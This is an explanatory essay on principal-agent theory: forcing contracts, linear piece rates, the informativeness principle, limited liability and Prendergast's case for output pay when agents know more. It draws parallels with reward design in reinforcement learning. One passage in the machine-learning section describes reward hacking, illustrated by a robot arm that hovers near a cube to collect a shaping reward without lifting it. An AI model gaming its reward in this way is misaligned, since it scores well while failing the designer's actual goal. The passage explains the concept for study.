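# Output-based and input-based incentives in principal-agent theory, and their parallel in machine-learning rewards

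## The choice between paying for results and paying for conduct

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own. Examples include an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a company's shareholders and its chief executive. Broadly, the principal can base the agent's pay on input or output. Input is what the agent does, including hours worked, effort and methods. Output is the result, which usually depends partly on luck. Organization theorists call these two arrangements behavior-based and outcome-based contracts.

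People who train machine-learning systems face a similar choice. They can reward a system for the final result of an attempt or for the steps it takes along the way. Economists have had a formal theory of paying for results or conduct for about fifty years, but people worried about the choice in practice long before that.

### A farm owner and a grower

The first contracts of this kind were probably between landlords and tenants in agriculture, according to Laffont and Martimort's textbook draft *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001). For example, a farm owner might hire a grower for one season to raise tomatoes. The grower can work carefully or carelessly. Careful work gives an 80% chance of a good harvest, worth $50,000, and a 20% chance of a poor one, worth $20,000. Careless work cuts the chance of a good harvest to 40%. The grower would want $6,000 to make up for the extra effort of working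 carefully. He could instead take another job worth $14,000 to him.

On average, careful work brings in $44,000 and careless work $32,000. Care therefore adds $12,000 and costs the grower $6,000, so it is worthwhile, and the owner needs a way to get the grower to work carefully.

In economists' notation, the grower chooses effort e, and the harvest is worth x, which depends on e and on luck, ε, such as weather and pests. The owner offers a contract s(x), which sets the payment for each possible harvest. The grower gets u(s(x)) − c(e), where u(s(x)) is what the payment is worth to him and c(e) is the cost of his effort. The owner keeps x − s(x). Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), sets out the standard version, in which the owner chooses the contract and a target effort to maximize E[x − s(x) | e], her average profit given that effort, subject to two constraints.

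The first is that the agent must prefer to accept:

E[u(s(x)) − c(e) | e] ≥ Ū

Here Ū is what the agent could get elsewhere, which is $14,000 for the grower. This condition is the participation constraint. Laffont and Martimort point out that Adam Smith had the rough idea in 1776, when he wrote that wages must at least keep a worker alive.

The second is that, having accepted, the agent must prefer the intended action to any other:

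E[u(s(x)) − c(e) | e] ≥ E[u(s(x)) − c(e′) | e′] for every other effort e′

This is the incentive constraint, and economists call a contract that meets it incentive compatible. A contract can satisfy one constraint and break the other. Suppose the owner pays a flat $20,000 and never visits the field. The grower is happy to sign, but then has no reason to take care, since he collects the same $20,000 either way.

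Input-based pay depends on what the grower does, so someone has to observe the grower's conduct. That flat wage is the same whatever the grower does, so it isn't input-based.

### When the owner can see the work

Now suppose the owner can see exactly how the grower works and knows that she wants careful work. She offers $20,000 for careful work and nothing otherwise. Holmström (1979) calls this a forcing contract in *Moral hazard and observability*.

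The incentive constraint then takes care of itself, because any departure from careful work costs the grower his whole wage. Only participation is left. The owner needs a wage w that just matches the grower's other job plus the cost of his effort:

u(w) = Ū + c(e)

For the farm, that is $14,000 + $6,000 = $20,000. The owner clears $24,000 on average, the most she could get under any arrangement. Economists call this the first-best.

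Under input-based pay, the wage stays the same whether the harvest is good or poor. Laffont and Martimort note that the agent is then fully insured, while the principal, who is risk-neutral in the standard model, bears all the risk. A single contract therefore gives both the right incentive and the right sharing of risk. Autor (2003) makes the same point in *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, his lecture notes for labor economists, and remarks that in this simple form perhaps "it's not such a deep problem." Ross had reached a similar view in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973). He argued that if the fee can depend directly on the act, the principal can always choose a fee that forces the act she wants, and the theory loses much of its interest.

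Paying for conduct works only if the owner can see the grower's effort, knows which effort to ask for, and has someone else who can confirm what happened. Laffont and Martimort assume a court that can also observe the effort and impose the penalty. Without one, an owner who says the grower was careless has only her word against his.

### Paying for the harvest instead

The owner faces moral hazard when the agent's action affects her but she cannot observe it or write a contract on it. She can still see the harvest, so she might pay $23,000 after a good one and $8,000 after a poor one. Careful work then earns the grower $20,000 on average, or $14,000 after subtracting $6,000 for his effort. Careless work also earns him $14,000 on average, so he is indifferent between the two. A slightly wider gap between the payments would make him prefer careful work.

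She could also rent him the field for $24,000 and let him keep the crop. The table compares the four contracts for a grower who cares only about his average income.

| Contract | Grower's gain, careful | Grower's gain, careless | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $20,000, nobody checks | $14,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 only for careful work | $14,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $23,000 if good, $8,000 if poor | $14,000 | $14,000 | $24,000 |
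| Grower rents the field for $24,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |

The last three do equally well, so hidden effort alone need not leave the owner worse off. Holmström lists three situations in which she can do as well as if she had watched the grower. In the first, there is no luck, so she can work out his effort from the harvest. In the second, the one in the table, the grower is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares about his average income and not about how much it swings. In the third, luck can add only between zero and one ton to what effort produces. A harvest smaller than the agreed effort alone would produce then proves that the grower slacked. The owner can threaten to punish such a harvest so severely that he never risks it, and he is certain to escape the punishment if he puts in the agreed effort.

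Real growers mind swings in income. One with a family to feed will want extra pay to accept either $23,000 or $8,000, depending on the weather, instead of a steady $20,000. That extra pay is the risk premium, the basic cost of output-based pay.

Most output-based contracts are less crude than a good-or-poor bonus. If the owner weighs every crate, she can pay a fixed sum plus an amount per kilo. Autor writes such a contract as w = α + βq, where w is pay, q is measured output, α is the fixed part and β is the piece rate, the extra pay per unit. In the extreme case, the owner rents out the field. The grower then keeps the whole value of every extra kilo, and the fixed part is negative because he pays the owner. The weight on the scales is the performance measure, the recorded quantity that pay depends on. It may differ from what the owner values, which could include flavor or the state of the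 soil next spring.

### What can go wrong with paying for conduct

Monitoring an agent is often too expensive. Ross thought that a principal might in theory be able to monitor the agent's actions but that it "would not be economically viable to do so", and Holmstrom similarly says that full observation is usually impossible or prohibitively costly. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe the principal as "unable or unwilling" to keep track of the action. A farm owner, for example, could watch her worker all summer, but she would then lose most of the benefit of hiring someone. Effort is hidden largely because monitoring costs too much, and that cost can change.

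Paying for conduct also runs into trouble when the owner sees everything the grower does but doesn't know what to ask for. Some weeks call for spraying and others for leaving the plants alone, and the grower can tell which because he is there. If the contract prescribes spraying every Tuesday, he will spray even when he knows he shouldn't. Autor works through a model by George Baker in which the agent learns, after signing, how much good effort will do that day. The principal can see effort and pay for a sensible amount of it on average, but paying for effort alone no longer gives the first-best, because she never learns when the effort was worth making.

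Some valued work is measured only partly or not at all. The owner can count the grower's hours but not his attention, so hourly pay rewards him for the hours alone. Economists call this the multitask problem, in which paying for measured work draws effort away from valued work that isn't measured. Output-based pay has the same problem, since weighing the crop doesn't measure the condition of the soil. More measurement doesn't help with some qualities, such as a tomato's flavor, because the parties can't describe them in terms a court could enforce. Economists call this noncontractible quality.

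### Where the theory came from

These problems were known long before 1970. Laffont and Martimort recount that Smith reported French landowners complaining that their sharecroppers used the master's cattle to haul goods when they should have been plowing. The sharecroppers kept all the money from hauling but only half the crop. Smith also worried that workers on piece rates would ruin their health. In 1835 Charles Babbage wished for machines that could record how much work a man had done, so that masters and workmen would quarrel less.

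A general model emerged in the 1970s. Ross gave the principal and the agent their modern definitions in 1973. In his version the agent cares only about the fee and does not dislike work, so the two parties disagree only over risk. (Barry Mitnick, a political scientist by training whose version dealt with institutions, says in *Papers on the Theory of Agency* that he and Ross came to the idea independently that year.) James Mirrlees put the cost of effort at the center in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, which dates from 1975 but appeared in a journal only in 1999. He also treated the agent as choosing the probabilities of the various outcomes, instead of tracking effort and luck separately. In the harvest example, working carefully means choosing an 80% chance of a good harvest at a cost of $6,000.

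Holmström built on that in 1979 by asking when extra information about the agent's action would improve a contract based on the payoff alone. He found that any such information helps, however imperfect, which explains why real contracts draw on so much besides the payoff. He came to the subject through a job as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, when he was about 23. He collected figures from factories for a planning model and grew increasingly concerned that the factories were skewing the figures to get more investment.

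### The same choice in machine learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error. At each moment the system is in some state and takes an action, according to a rule called its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The full record of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. The designer writes a reward function that attaches numbers to what happens, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is the return (designers often discount later rewards). Because the policy and the surroundings both involve chance, the same policy can produce many trajectories, and what training tries to raise is the average over them, the expected return:

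J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π]

Here π is the policy and r₁ to r_T are the rewards at each step. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

The designer has to decide which points in the trajectory to reward. An outcome reward comes only at the end. For example, a language model solving a mathematics problem gets 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning. A shaped reward adds something for intermediate steps, either for progress or for how the work is done. For example, a robot arm learning to pick up a cube gets a small reward for every centimeter its gripper moves closer, before it lifts anything. For written reasoning, designers sometimes train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. With either kind of reward, a system can score well without doing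 what its designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. A simple case is a robot arm that collects the reward for approaching the cube and then hovers beside it without lifting it.

In both principal-agent theory and machine learning, somebody wants a result, someone or something else does the work, and a rule written in advance turns a record of that work into a number. The grower chooses the effort that maximizes his expected pay minus the burden of the work, and training moves a policy toward the highest expected return. The resemblance is closest in Mirrlees's version of the problem, where the agent chooses a probability distribution over outcomes, much as a policy and its environment together determine a probability distribution over trajectories. The practical problems are also similar. A reward for the final answer gives no credit for good work that ends badly, just as a careful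 grower loses his bonus after a bad summer. A reward for steps depends on the designer knowing which steps are good, just as an instruction to spray on Tuesdays depends on the owner knowing when to spray.

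## How chance in the outcome makes output pay expensive

The more the grower's pay depends on the harvest, the harder he works, but the larger the risk premium the owner has to pay him. Beyond some point, a stronger incentive isn't worth the extra premium. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) find that point using a model they developed in 1987, which has become the usual starting point for work on incentive pay.

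### The linear contract

Suppose output is effort plus luck:

x = e + ε

One unit of effort yields one unit of output on average, and a unit of output is worth one unit of money to the principal. Luck, ε, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ². Pay is w = α + βx, where α is a fixed sum and β is the piece rate for each unit of output x.

Effort costs the agent c(e) in money terms, and each extra unit costs him more than the one before. He also dislikes uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he has constant absolute risk aversion, so he would want the same extra payment to accept a given gamble whether he was rich or poor. His utility is then −exp(−r(w − c(e))), where r measures his aversion to risk.

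These assumptions make the cost of risk easy to calculate. To an agent like this, a normally distributed income is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance. Economists call that figure the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum he would like just as much as the gamble. Luck moves his pay by βε, which has variance β²σ², so his certainty equivalent is

CE = α + βe − c(e) − ½rβ²σ²

The last term is the risk premium. Because β enters squared, doubling the piece rate quadruples the premium.

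The agent now picks his effort. Another unit earns him β on average and costs him c′(e), his marginal cost, so he keeps going until

c′(e) = β

The risk premium doesn't affect this choice, because working harder raises his average pay without changing how much it swings.

The principal is risk-neutral and keeps e − α − βe on average. Adding that to the agent's certainty equivalent gives their joint surplus:

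e − c(e) − ½rβ²σ²

The fixed sum α has dropped out of the surplus because the agent receives whatever the principal pays. She can therefore choose β to make the surplus as large as possible, then set α just high enough that he accepts.

Raising β slightly increases effort by 1/c″, where c″ is the rate at which marginal cost climbs. Each extra unit of effort produces 1 and costs c′(e), which equals β, so the gain is (1 − β)/c″. Meanwhile the risk premium grows by rβσ². At the best piece rate the gain and the cost are equal:

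(1 − β)/c″ = rβσ²

This rearranges to

β = 1/(1 + r c″ σ²)

If the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0) or luck plays no part in output (σ² = 0), β is 1 and the agent keeps the full value of every extra unit, like the grower who rents the field. Otherwise β lies between 0 and 1, and it falls as the agent becomes more averse to risk or output becomes noisier. It also falls as c″ rises. When the marginal cost of effort climbs steeply, a higher piece rate brings little extra effort but still adds risk, so the principal sets a lower one.

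### A worked example

Suppose c(e) = e²/2, so c″ = 1 and the agent's effort equals his piece rate. With r = 2 and σ² = 1.5, the best piece rate is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The table compares it with some alternatives.

| Piece rate | Effort | Output minus cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
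| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

If the principal could observe effort, she would ask for one unit and pay a fixed wage, and the surplus would be 0.5. If one unit is worth $10,000, that surplus is $5,000, compared with the $1,250 she can get by paying for output. A piece rate of 1 would make the agent work as hard as in that case, but the risk premium would be three times the value of his work net of his effort.

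The principal loses 0.375 by not seeing effort. Only 0.094 of that is the risk premium she pays the agent. The other 0.281 is the lost value of work that would have been worth doing if she didn't have to pay the agent for bearing risk, so most of the loss doesn't show up in pay.

The example also favors output pay by assuming that the first bit of effort costs the agent almost nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when it does cost something, the piece rate has to exceed that cost before the agent does any work, so even a little effort requires a risk premium well above zero. Suppose the cost is c(e) = 0.2e + e²/2. If effort were observable, the surplus would be 0.32. With output pay, the best piece rate that induces any effort is still 0.25, but it produces only 0.05 of effort and a surplus of −0.055. The principal is better off offering no incentive and getting no effort, even though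 the work is worth doing.

### Why a constant piece rate

The derivation assumed a straight-line contract, but in a famous example Mirrlees found that another shape does better. When luck is normally distributed, an extremely low output is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so the principal can set a very low threshold and threaten a severe penalty for output below it. A diligent agent almost never falls below the threshold, so he bears almost no risk. By making the threshold lower and the penalty harsher, the principal can get as close as she likes to the first-best.

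Nobody writes contracts like that, and Holmström considers the example extremely unrealistic because its agent chooses effort only once and never learns how things are going. A real salesperson with a monthly target can see her running total. If she has already hit the target, or is hopelessly short with three days left, she may push sales into next month to get a head start. Under a constant commission, each extra sale earns her the same amount however much she has already sold.

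Holmstrom and Milgrom proved in 1987 that if the agent can adjust effort continuously while watching results come in, and has the kind of risk aversion described above, the best of all possible contracts is linear in total output. The agent then works at a constant rate, and the best piece rate is the same as in the simple model. They think the result fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, when results come from persistent effort. Linear contracts can also be best for a different reason. Dütting and colleagues describe a result by Gabriel Carroll that when the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent, a linear contract gives her the highest guaranteed profit.

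### Adding a rough look at the work

Now suppose that the principal also gets a rough reading of effort itself, perhaps by visiting the field from time to time. Call the reading y = e + δ, where δ is an error unrelated to the weather, with variance 0.5. She can pay on both measures:

w = α + β₁x + β₂y

An extra unit of effort raises both x and y, so the agent responds to the combined rate, β₁ + β₂. The risk premium is ½r(1.5β₁² + 0.5β₂²). For any combined rate, the principal wants the split with the smallest risk premium, which happens when 1.5β₁ = 0.5β₂. That puts a quarter of the weight on output and three quarters on the reading of effort. Each measure's weight is inversely proportional to its variance.

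The weighted average of the two measures has a variance of 0.375, a quarter of the variance of output. Putting that into the formula gives a combined rate of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.375), or about 0.571, and a surplus of about 0.286. The rate on output drops from 0.25 to 0.143, yet the agent works more than twice as hard. Paying on the visits alone would give a surplus of 0.25, so paying on the harvest as well still raises the surplus.

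All else equal, the weight on output shrinks as the visits become more accurate. If they revealed effort exactly, output would add no information about effort, and the principal could use the forcing contract and collect the full 0.5. If the harvest depended on effort alone, she would have no use for the visits. When the visits are inexact and the harvest also depends on the weather, she should use both, because a visit helps her tell the grower's effort from the weather. This is why pay includes input measures even when output is easy to measure.

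### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom's 1979 result on extra information is a much more general version of this, and economists now call it the informativeness principle (Steven Shavell reached a similar result the same year). An additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the existing measures already carry. "Valuable" means that a contract using the signal can make both parties strictly better off. Formally, the signal y is worthless when the joint probability of x and y given effort splits into two parts:

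f(x, y | e) = g(x, y) · h(x, e)

Effort then affects the probabilities only through x, and anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y.

The reason is easiest to see with two effort levels. Holmström's lecture gives the condition that the best contract s(x) must satisfy when the principal wants high effort:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u′(s) is what one more dollar is worth to the agent when his pay is s. It falls as pay rises, so a higher right-hand side means higher pay. The constants λ and μ are set so that he accepts the job and prefers to work hard. The ratio f_L/f_H is the likelihood of the result under low effort divided by its likelihood under high effort.

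On the tomato farm, a good harvest has a 40% chance under careless work and an 80% chance under careful work. The ratio is 1/2 and the bracket is +1/2, so the grower gets a bonus. For a poor harvest the ratio is 60% over 20%, or 3, and the bracket is −2, so he gets a much larger penalty. The owner sets pay as if she were a statistician weighing evidence of carelessness. Holmström finds this surprising, because in the model she already knows that the grower will be careful, since she designed the contract to make him so. But he has no reason to take care unless she commits to treating a poor harvest as evidence against him.

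Suppose a passer-by also reports whether the rows look tidy. Whatever the weather, they look tidy 60% of the time under careful work and 50% of the time under careless work. This is weak evidence, but after a poor harvest it lowers the ratio from 3 to 2.5 if the rows were tidy and raises it to 3.75 if they weren't. The best contract therefore pays the grower somewhat more after a poor harvest if the rows were tidy than if they weren't.

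Holmstrom showed that even a very noisy signal is worth using, because the principal can give it a very small weight, which adds a real incentive and almost no risk. The gain may be tiny, though. In the worked example, a reading of effort with a variance of 150 should get 1% of the weight, and it raises the surplus by less than 0.001. The principle assumes that the signal is free, and Holmstrom says explicitly that it doesn't establish how much a signal is worth. He suggests cheaper ways of collecting information, such as investigating only when the result is bad or checking at random.

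A signal about luck rather than effort can also be useful. Suppose that, of the 1.5 variance in the grower's harvest, 1.0 comes from weather that affects the neighboring farm equally and 0.5 from luck that affects only him. The variance of the neighbor's harvest splits the same way. The best linear contract then pays the grower 0.375 for each unit he produces and deducts 0.25 for each unit the neighbor produces, which raises the surplus from 0.125 to about 0.188. The deduction removes some of the weather risk from his pay, though it may look unfair because he has no control over his neighbor's crop. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can discourage them from helping each other.

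The same logic explains when to ignore a measure. If a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the thief takes, then an insurer who knows a break-in happened learns nothing more about the precautions from the size of the loss. A risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, however large.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb report in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in the study of moral hazard, and that researchers have used it to judge whether companies pay their chief executives efficiently. But Holmstrom's proof assumes that the agent has a single best level of effort under the original contract, which he admits is hard to verify outside specific cases. He also notes that an informative signal may not help if the parties restrict themselves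 to one kind of contract, such as a linear one.

### When the agent can't pay for bad luck

So far, noise has made output pay expensive because the agent dislikes risk. A learning system has no income at risk, but noise means it needs more attempts. Among people, noise can make output pay expensive even when the agent is risk-neutral.

The risk-neutral grower in the earlier example was willing to take $8,000 after a poor harvest because he could get $23,000 after a good one. Suppose his pay can't fall below some minimum, either by law or because he has too little money, a constraint economists call limited liability. The owner must still pay him $15,000 more after a good harvest than after a poor one to make careful work worth the $6,000 it costs him. Care raises the chance of a good harvest by 40 percentage points, and 40% of $15,000 is $6,000. If she can't lower his pay after a poor harvest,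 she has to keep that gap by raising his pay after a good one.

| Lowest pay allowed | Pay after a good harvest | Average pay | Grower's gain above his other job | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $23,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $11,000 | $26,000 | $23,000 | $3,000 | $21,000 |
| $14,000 | $29,000 | $26,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |

The grower's gain is an agency rent, meaning pay beyond what he would need to accept the job. He earns it because luck can produce the bonus without care. A careless grower would still have a good harvest 40% of the time, so with a $14,000 minimum he would average $20,000. The contract has to leave him at least that well off if he works carefully. If careless work never produced a good harvest, the rent would disappear.

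In the last row, the owner's profit is the same as if she paid a flat $14,000 and accepted careless work. Care is worth $12,000 and costs the grower $6,000, but getting him to take care raises her wage bill by $12,000. If care cost him even slightly more, she would stop encouraging it. If she could see his work, she could pay $20,000 for care and keep $24,000, since that wage is above the minimum in every row. So limited liability gives her a reason to watch even an agent who doesn't mind risk.

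Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 1983) analyzes a version in which the agent learns how favorable conditions are after signing but before choosing his effort. In its numerical example, good and bad seasons are equally likely, and producing output x costs the agent x² in a bad season and x²/4 in a good one. The efficient outputs are 1/2 in a bad season and 2 in a good one, for an average surplus of 0.625. If the agent had to honor any deal, the principal could charge him 0.625 for the right to keep everything he produced. The agent would break even on average but lose 0.375 in a bad season.

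That deal fails if the agent can quit without penalty, because he would leave in bad seasons. The principal then has to cover his costs when conditions are bad. But in a good season he can produce the bad-season amount at a lower cost and keep the difference, so she has to pay him extra to produce more. She can reduce that extra payment by asking for less in bad seasons, though this gives up worthwhile output. Sappington found that she should ask for 2/7 instead of the efficient 1/2. Her average profit is then about 0.571, compared with 0.531 if she insisted on the efficient amount in both seasons.

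Limited liability also affects the shape of the contract. Innes (1990), in *Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices*, considered a risk-neutral investor and a risk-neutral entrepreneur who chooses effort before knowing how the business will turn out. If the investor must never receive less when the business earns more, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the investor takes everything up to a fixed amount and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. Since the investor can't make the entrepreneur pay for a failure, the strongest available incentive is to leave him with nothing after a bad result and all of any extra earnings after a good one.

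### What the theory predicts

The linear model implies that noisier work should carry a lower piece rate if agents are equally risk-averse and respond equally to pay. In the worked example, doubling the variance of output from 1.5 to 3 cuts the best piece rate from 0.25 to about 0.14.

Under limited liability, the prediction is less simple. If bad luck became more common on the tomato farm, so that care raised the chance of a good harvest by only 20 percentage points, the owner would need a $30,000 pay gap between good and bad harvests to encourage care, twice as large as before. More noise would raise the bonus further, until she stopped trying to encourage care and dropped the bonus.

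Economists have mostly tested the linear model's version. The standard test checks whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain environments, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reports that this test has not had much success.

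## When the agent knows better than the principal what to do

Prendergast grouped the published tests by occupation and counted a study as showing a relationship only if the relationship was significant at the 5 percent level. The linear model predicts that the studies will fall in the first column of the table.

| Occupation | Riskier settings, weaker output pay | No clear relationship | Riskier settings, stronger output pay |
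|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The executive studies mostly compare the share of the company an executive owns with the volatility of its stock returns. The sharecropping studies compare the share of the crop a farmer keeps with how much yields or profits vary. The franchising studies compare stores whose operators keep most of the profit with company-owned stores whose managers earn something closer to a salary. Seven other studies, on groups ranging from Japanese subcontractors to California gold miners, show no consistent pattern. Prendergast also points out that stock options are common in high-tech firms and bonuses are common in finance, though both industries are volatile.

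Risk premiums may still matter despite the tally. He discusses an explanation by Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini in which farmers who mind risk less choose riskier crops. Pay would then depend more on output for risky crops, even if every farmer wanted extra pay for bearing risk. When Ackerberg and Botticini allowed for this matching, they found that wealthier farmers, who can better afford a bad year, were more likely to rent their land outright, as the standard theory predicts.

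Prendergast accepts that risk costs matter but thinks uncertainty has a second effect that can outweigh them. In an uncertain setting, the principal often doesn't know what the agent should do.

### Knowing which job to do

His example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, checks that the manager carries them out, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the manager there and ties his pay to the project's profit. The standard theory predicts the opposite, because profit measures a manager's performance more precisely in Canada.

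He turns this into a model in which everyone is risk-neutral, so there is no risk premium. An agent can work on any one of n tasks. Task i produces

y_i = p_i + e_i

where e_i is his effort and p_i is how well the task happens to pay. The agent knows every p_i. The principal knows only that each is drawn from a distribution with variance σ². In the linear model, σ² measured luck that the agent couldn't foresee. Here it measures how far apart the tasks' payoffs tend to be, which the agent can see before he starts.

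The principal can observe effort at a cost of m_e or output at a higher cost, m_y. Prendergast uses m_y to stand for any drawback of output pay, including the distortions it causes. The agent gets a private benefit B from a favorite task, but the principal doesn't know which task that is. Prendergast assumes that B is too small to make the favorite worth doing when another task has a higher return.

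If the agent had no preference among the tasks, the principal could pay for effort and tell him to pick the best one, and he would have no reason not to. But even a slight preference makes him pick his favorite, because under input pay he earns the same on every task.

Suppose there are two tasks, and the principal expects both to pay zero on average, with normally distributed payoffs. Under input pay, the agent does his favorite, and its average payoff is zero. The surplus is

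e* − C(e*) + B − m_e

where e* is the efficient effort and C(e*) is its cost. Under output pay with a piece rate of 1, he picks the task that pays better. The higher of two independent draws from this distribution averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. His favorite is the better task only half the time, so he gets B/2 on average, and the surplus is

σ/√π + e* − C(e*) + B/2 − m_y

Output pay is therefore better when

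σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2

If m_y − m_e is 0.4 and B is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5, and output pay is better when σ exceeds about 0.89. With three tasks, the best one averages 1.5σ/√π and the agent gets his favorite a third of the time, so the threshold falls to about 0.63. The table shows the surplus when effort is worth 0.5 after its cost, m_e is 0.1 and m_y is 0.5.

| Spread of payoffs, σ | Input pay | Output pay, two tasks | Output pay, three tasks |
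|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Effort is the same in every cell, so output pay helps here by getting the agent to use what he knows about the tasks. This is the economic case for stating the goal and leaving the method open. The gain grows with σ, so this model predicts stronger output pay in more uncertain settings.

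Prendergast's theory also predicts more output pay in complex jobs, because a longer list of possible tasks makes it harder for the principal to name the right one. Economists usually expect complex jobs to have weak output pay, since much of the work in them is hard to measure. Prendergast thinks both effects are real and that his should be strongest in complex jobs with a good overall measure of performance.

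### How much the principal already knows

In the two-task example, the principal has no idea which task is better. Usually she has some idea. In another version, the payoffs are spread evenly over a range of length 2x, and one task's range sits higher than the other's by Δ. The principal can then tell the agent to do the task that looks better and pay him for effort. Letting him choose improves the average payoff by

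(2x − Δ)³ / 24x²

With x = 1, the gain from the agent's knowledge is 0.33 if the tasks look the same, 0.14 if one leads by 0.5, and 0.04 if it leads by 1. If the lead Δ is 2 or more, the task that looks better is always better, so the agent's knowledge has no value. The gain depends on how often the principal would choose wrongly, and an unpredictable payoff doesn't cause mistakes if she would pick the same task even with the agent's knowledge.

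Input pay can leave the agent some choice. With three tasks and moderate uncertainty, the principal may do best to rule out the least promising task, let the agent choose between the other two, and pay him for effort. She gives up some of the benefit of his knowledge but avoids the cost of measuring output. A tomato grower's contract might do this by listing approved sprays and letting him choose among them.

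The principal could also ask the agent what to do. He wants to do his favorite task, so his advice is biased, but he has no reason to lie about the others. Prendergast describes an arrangement for three tasks in which the agent names two, including his favorite and the principal's best option, and she picks one of them at random. This makes input pay more attractive, so she should switch to output pay only at a higher level of uncertainty. But she still loses something each time she picks the wrong task, and when the tasks differ enough, output pay is better.

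Sometimes neither party knows what the agent should be doing. A new company may change its plans every few weeks, and a contract that listed tasks would need rewriting each time. A contract that paid on profit wouldn't, because the agent could change his work as conditions changed. Here output pay avoids renegotiation, even if the agent knows no more than the principal when they sign.

### When the prediction reverses

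All of this assumes a good measure of output. If the measure is unreliable, output pay is less attractive, but that alone doesn't change the prediction. Prendergast models the problem by letting the effect of effort on the measure vary from its effect on true output, in a way that only the agent can see. The agent works hard when effort moves the measure a lot, whether or not it does much good. If this distortion has variance σ_μ² and effort costs e²/2, the best piece rate is 1/(1 + σ_μ²), and the surplus from effort falls from 1/2 to

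1 / (2(1 + σ_μ²))

If σ_μ² is 1, the loss is 0.25. In the two-task example above, this raises the value of σ below which output pay does better from about 0.89 to about 1.33. A larger σ_μ² favors output pay further.

The prediction that uncertainty favors output pay can reverse if uncertainty also makes the output measure easier to manipulate. A manager in Armenia might doctor the accounts to keep a failing project alive because he enjoys running it, and nonstandard accounting there might make this harder to catch. Similarly, a surgeon paid according to mortality rates could improve them by turning away risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice if he avoided difficult appendectomies, because they know what a normal appendectomy looks like, but they would have less to go on with experimental surgery. Strong output pay would therefore be unlikely in experimental surgery, even though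 the surgeon may know far more than the hospital.

He gets a full reversal, with output pay in stable settings and input pay in uncertain ones, only if effort also costs more to observe than output. Even then, the reversal holds only over some range of uncertainty. In his formula, manipulation spoils the agent's effort but not the agent's choice of task, so the loss from it can never exceed the value of the effort. The value of choosing the right task has no such limit, so output pay is better again when the tasks differ enough. If a manager could make a bad project look like the best one, manipulation would also spoil the choice of task, and the case for output pay would be weaker than the formula suggests.

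### Signs of delegation in the data

The explanation depends on how much discretion agents have, which researchers rarely observe. Prendergast argues that this biases the standard tests. If uncertainty leads to more discretion and discretion leads to output pay, a study that leaves out discretion will find that uncertainty and output pay rise together.

Evidence from franchising supports only part of his argument. He lists eight studies of whether companies franchise more when a store is costly to supervise directly. The studies' measures of this cost include distance from headquarters, a rural location, and having no other franchise nearby. All eight found more franchising where supervision was harder. This shows that costly monitoring pushes companies toward output pay, but not that ignorance about what to do has the same effect.

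Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study is a closer test. It measured a sector's risk by the likelihood of bankruptcy and found that companies in riskier sectors were more likely to franchise. Within franchise contracts, the link between risk and royalty rates was negative but not statistically significant. This fits the idea that risk affects whether a company delegates decisions, but has little or no positive effect on pay once it does. However, this is only one study, and noisy data could also explain the weak royalty estimate.

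The sharecropping evidence goes back to C. H. Hanumantha Rao, who compared rice and tobacco farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in 1971. He found that tobacco farmers were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop. The standard theory predicts the opposite, because tobacco yields were much less certain and tobacco farmers should therefore have shared the risk with their landlords. Rao's explanation was that tobacco farmers had more decisions to make. Land suited to rice was usually unsuitable for anything else, and a 10% rise in the price of rice increased the area planted by less than 1%. Rice farmers had almost no way to respond to the market, so there was little point in giving them a strong incentive to do so.

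Two studies that did measure discretion, one by Bentley MacLeod and Daniel Parent and one by Venky Nagar, found that workers with more of it had stronger incentive pay. Executives may be an exception consistent with the theory. If boards rarely constrain chief executives, then executives in stable and volatile companies have about the same freedom, so differences in delegation can't produce a positive relationship between volatility and incentive pay.

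### Paying for effort and results together

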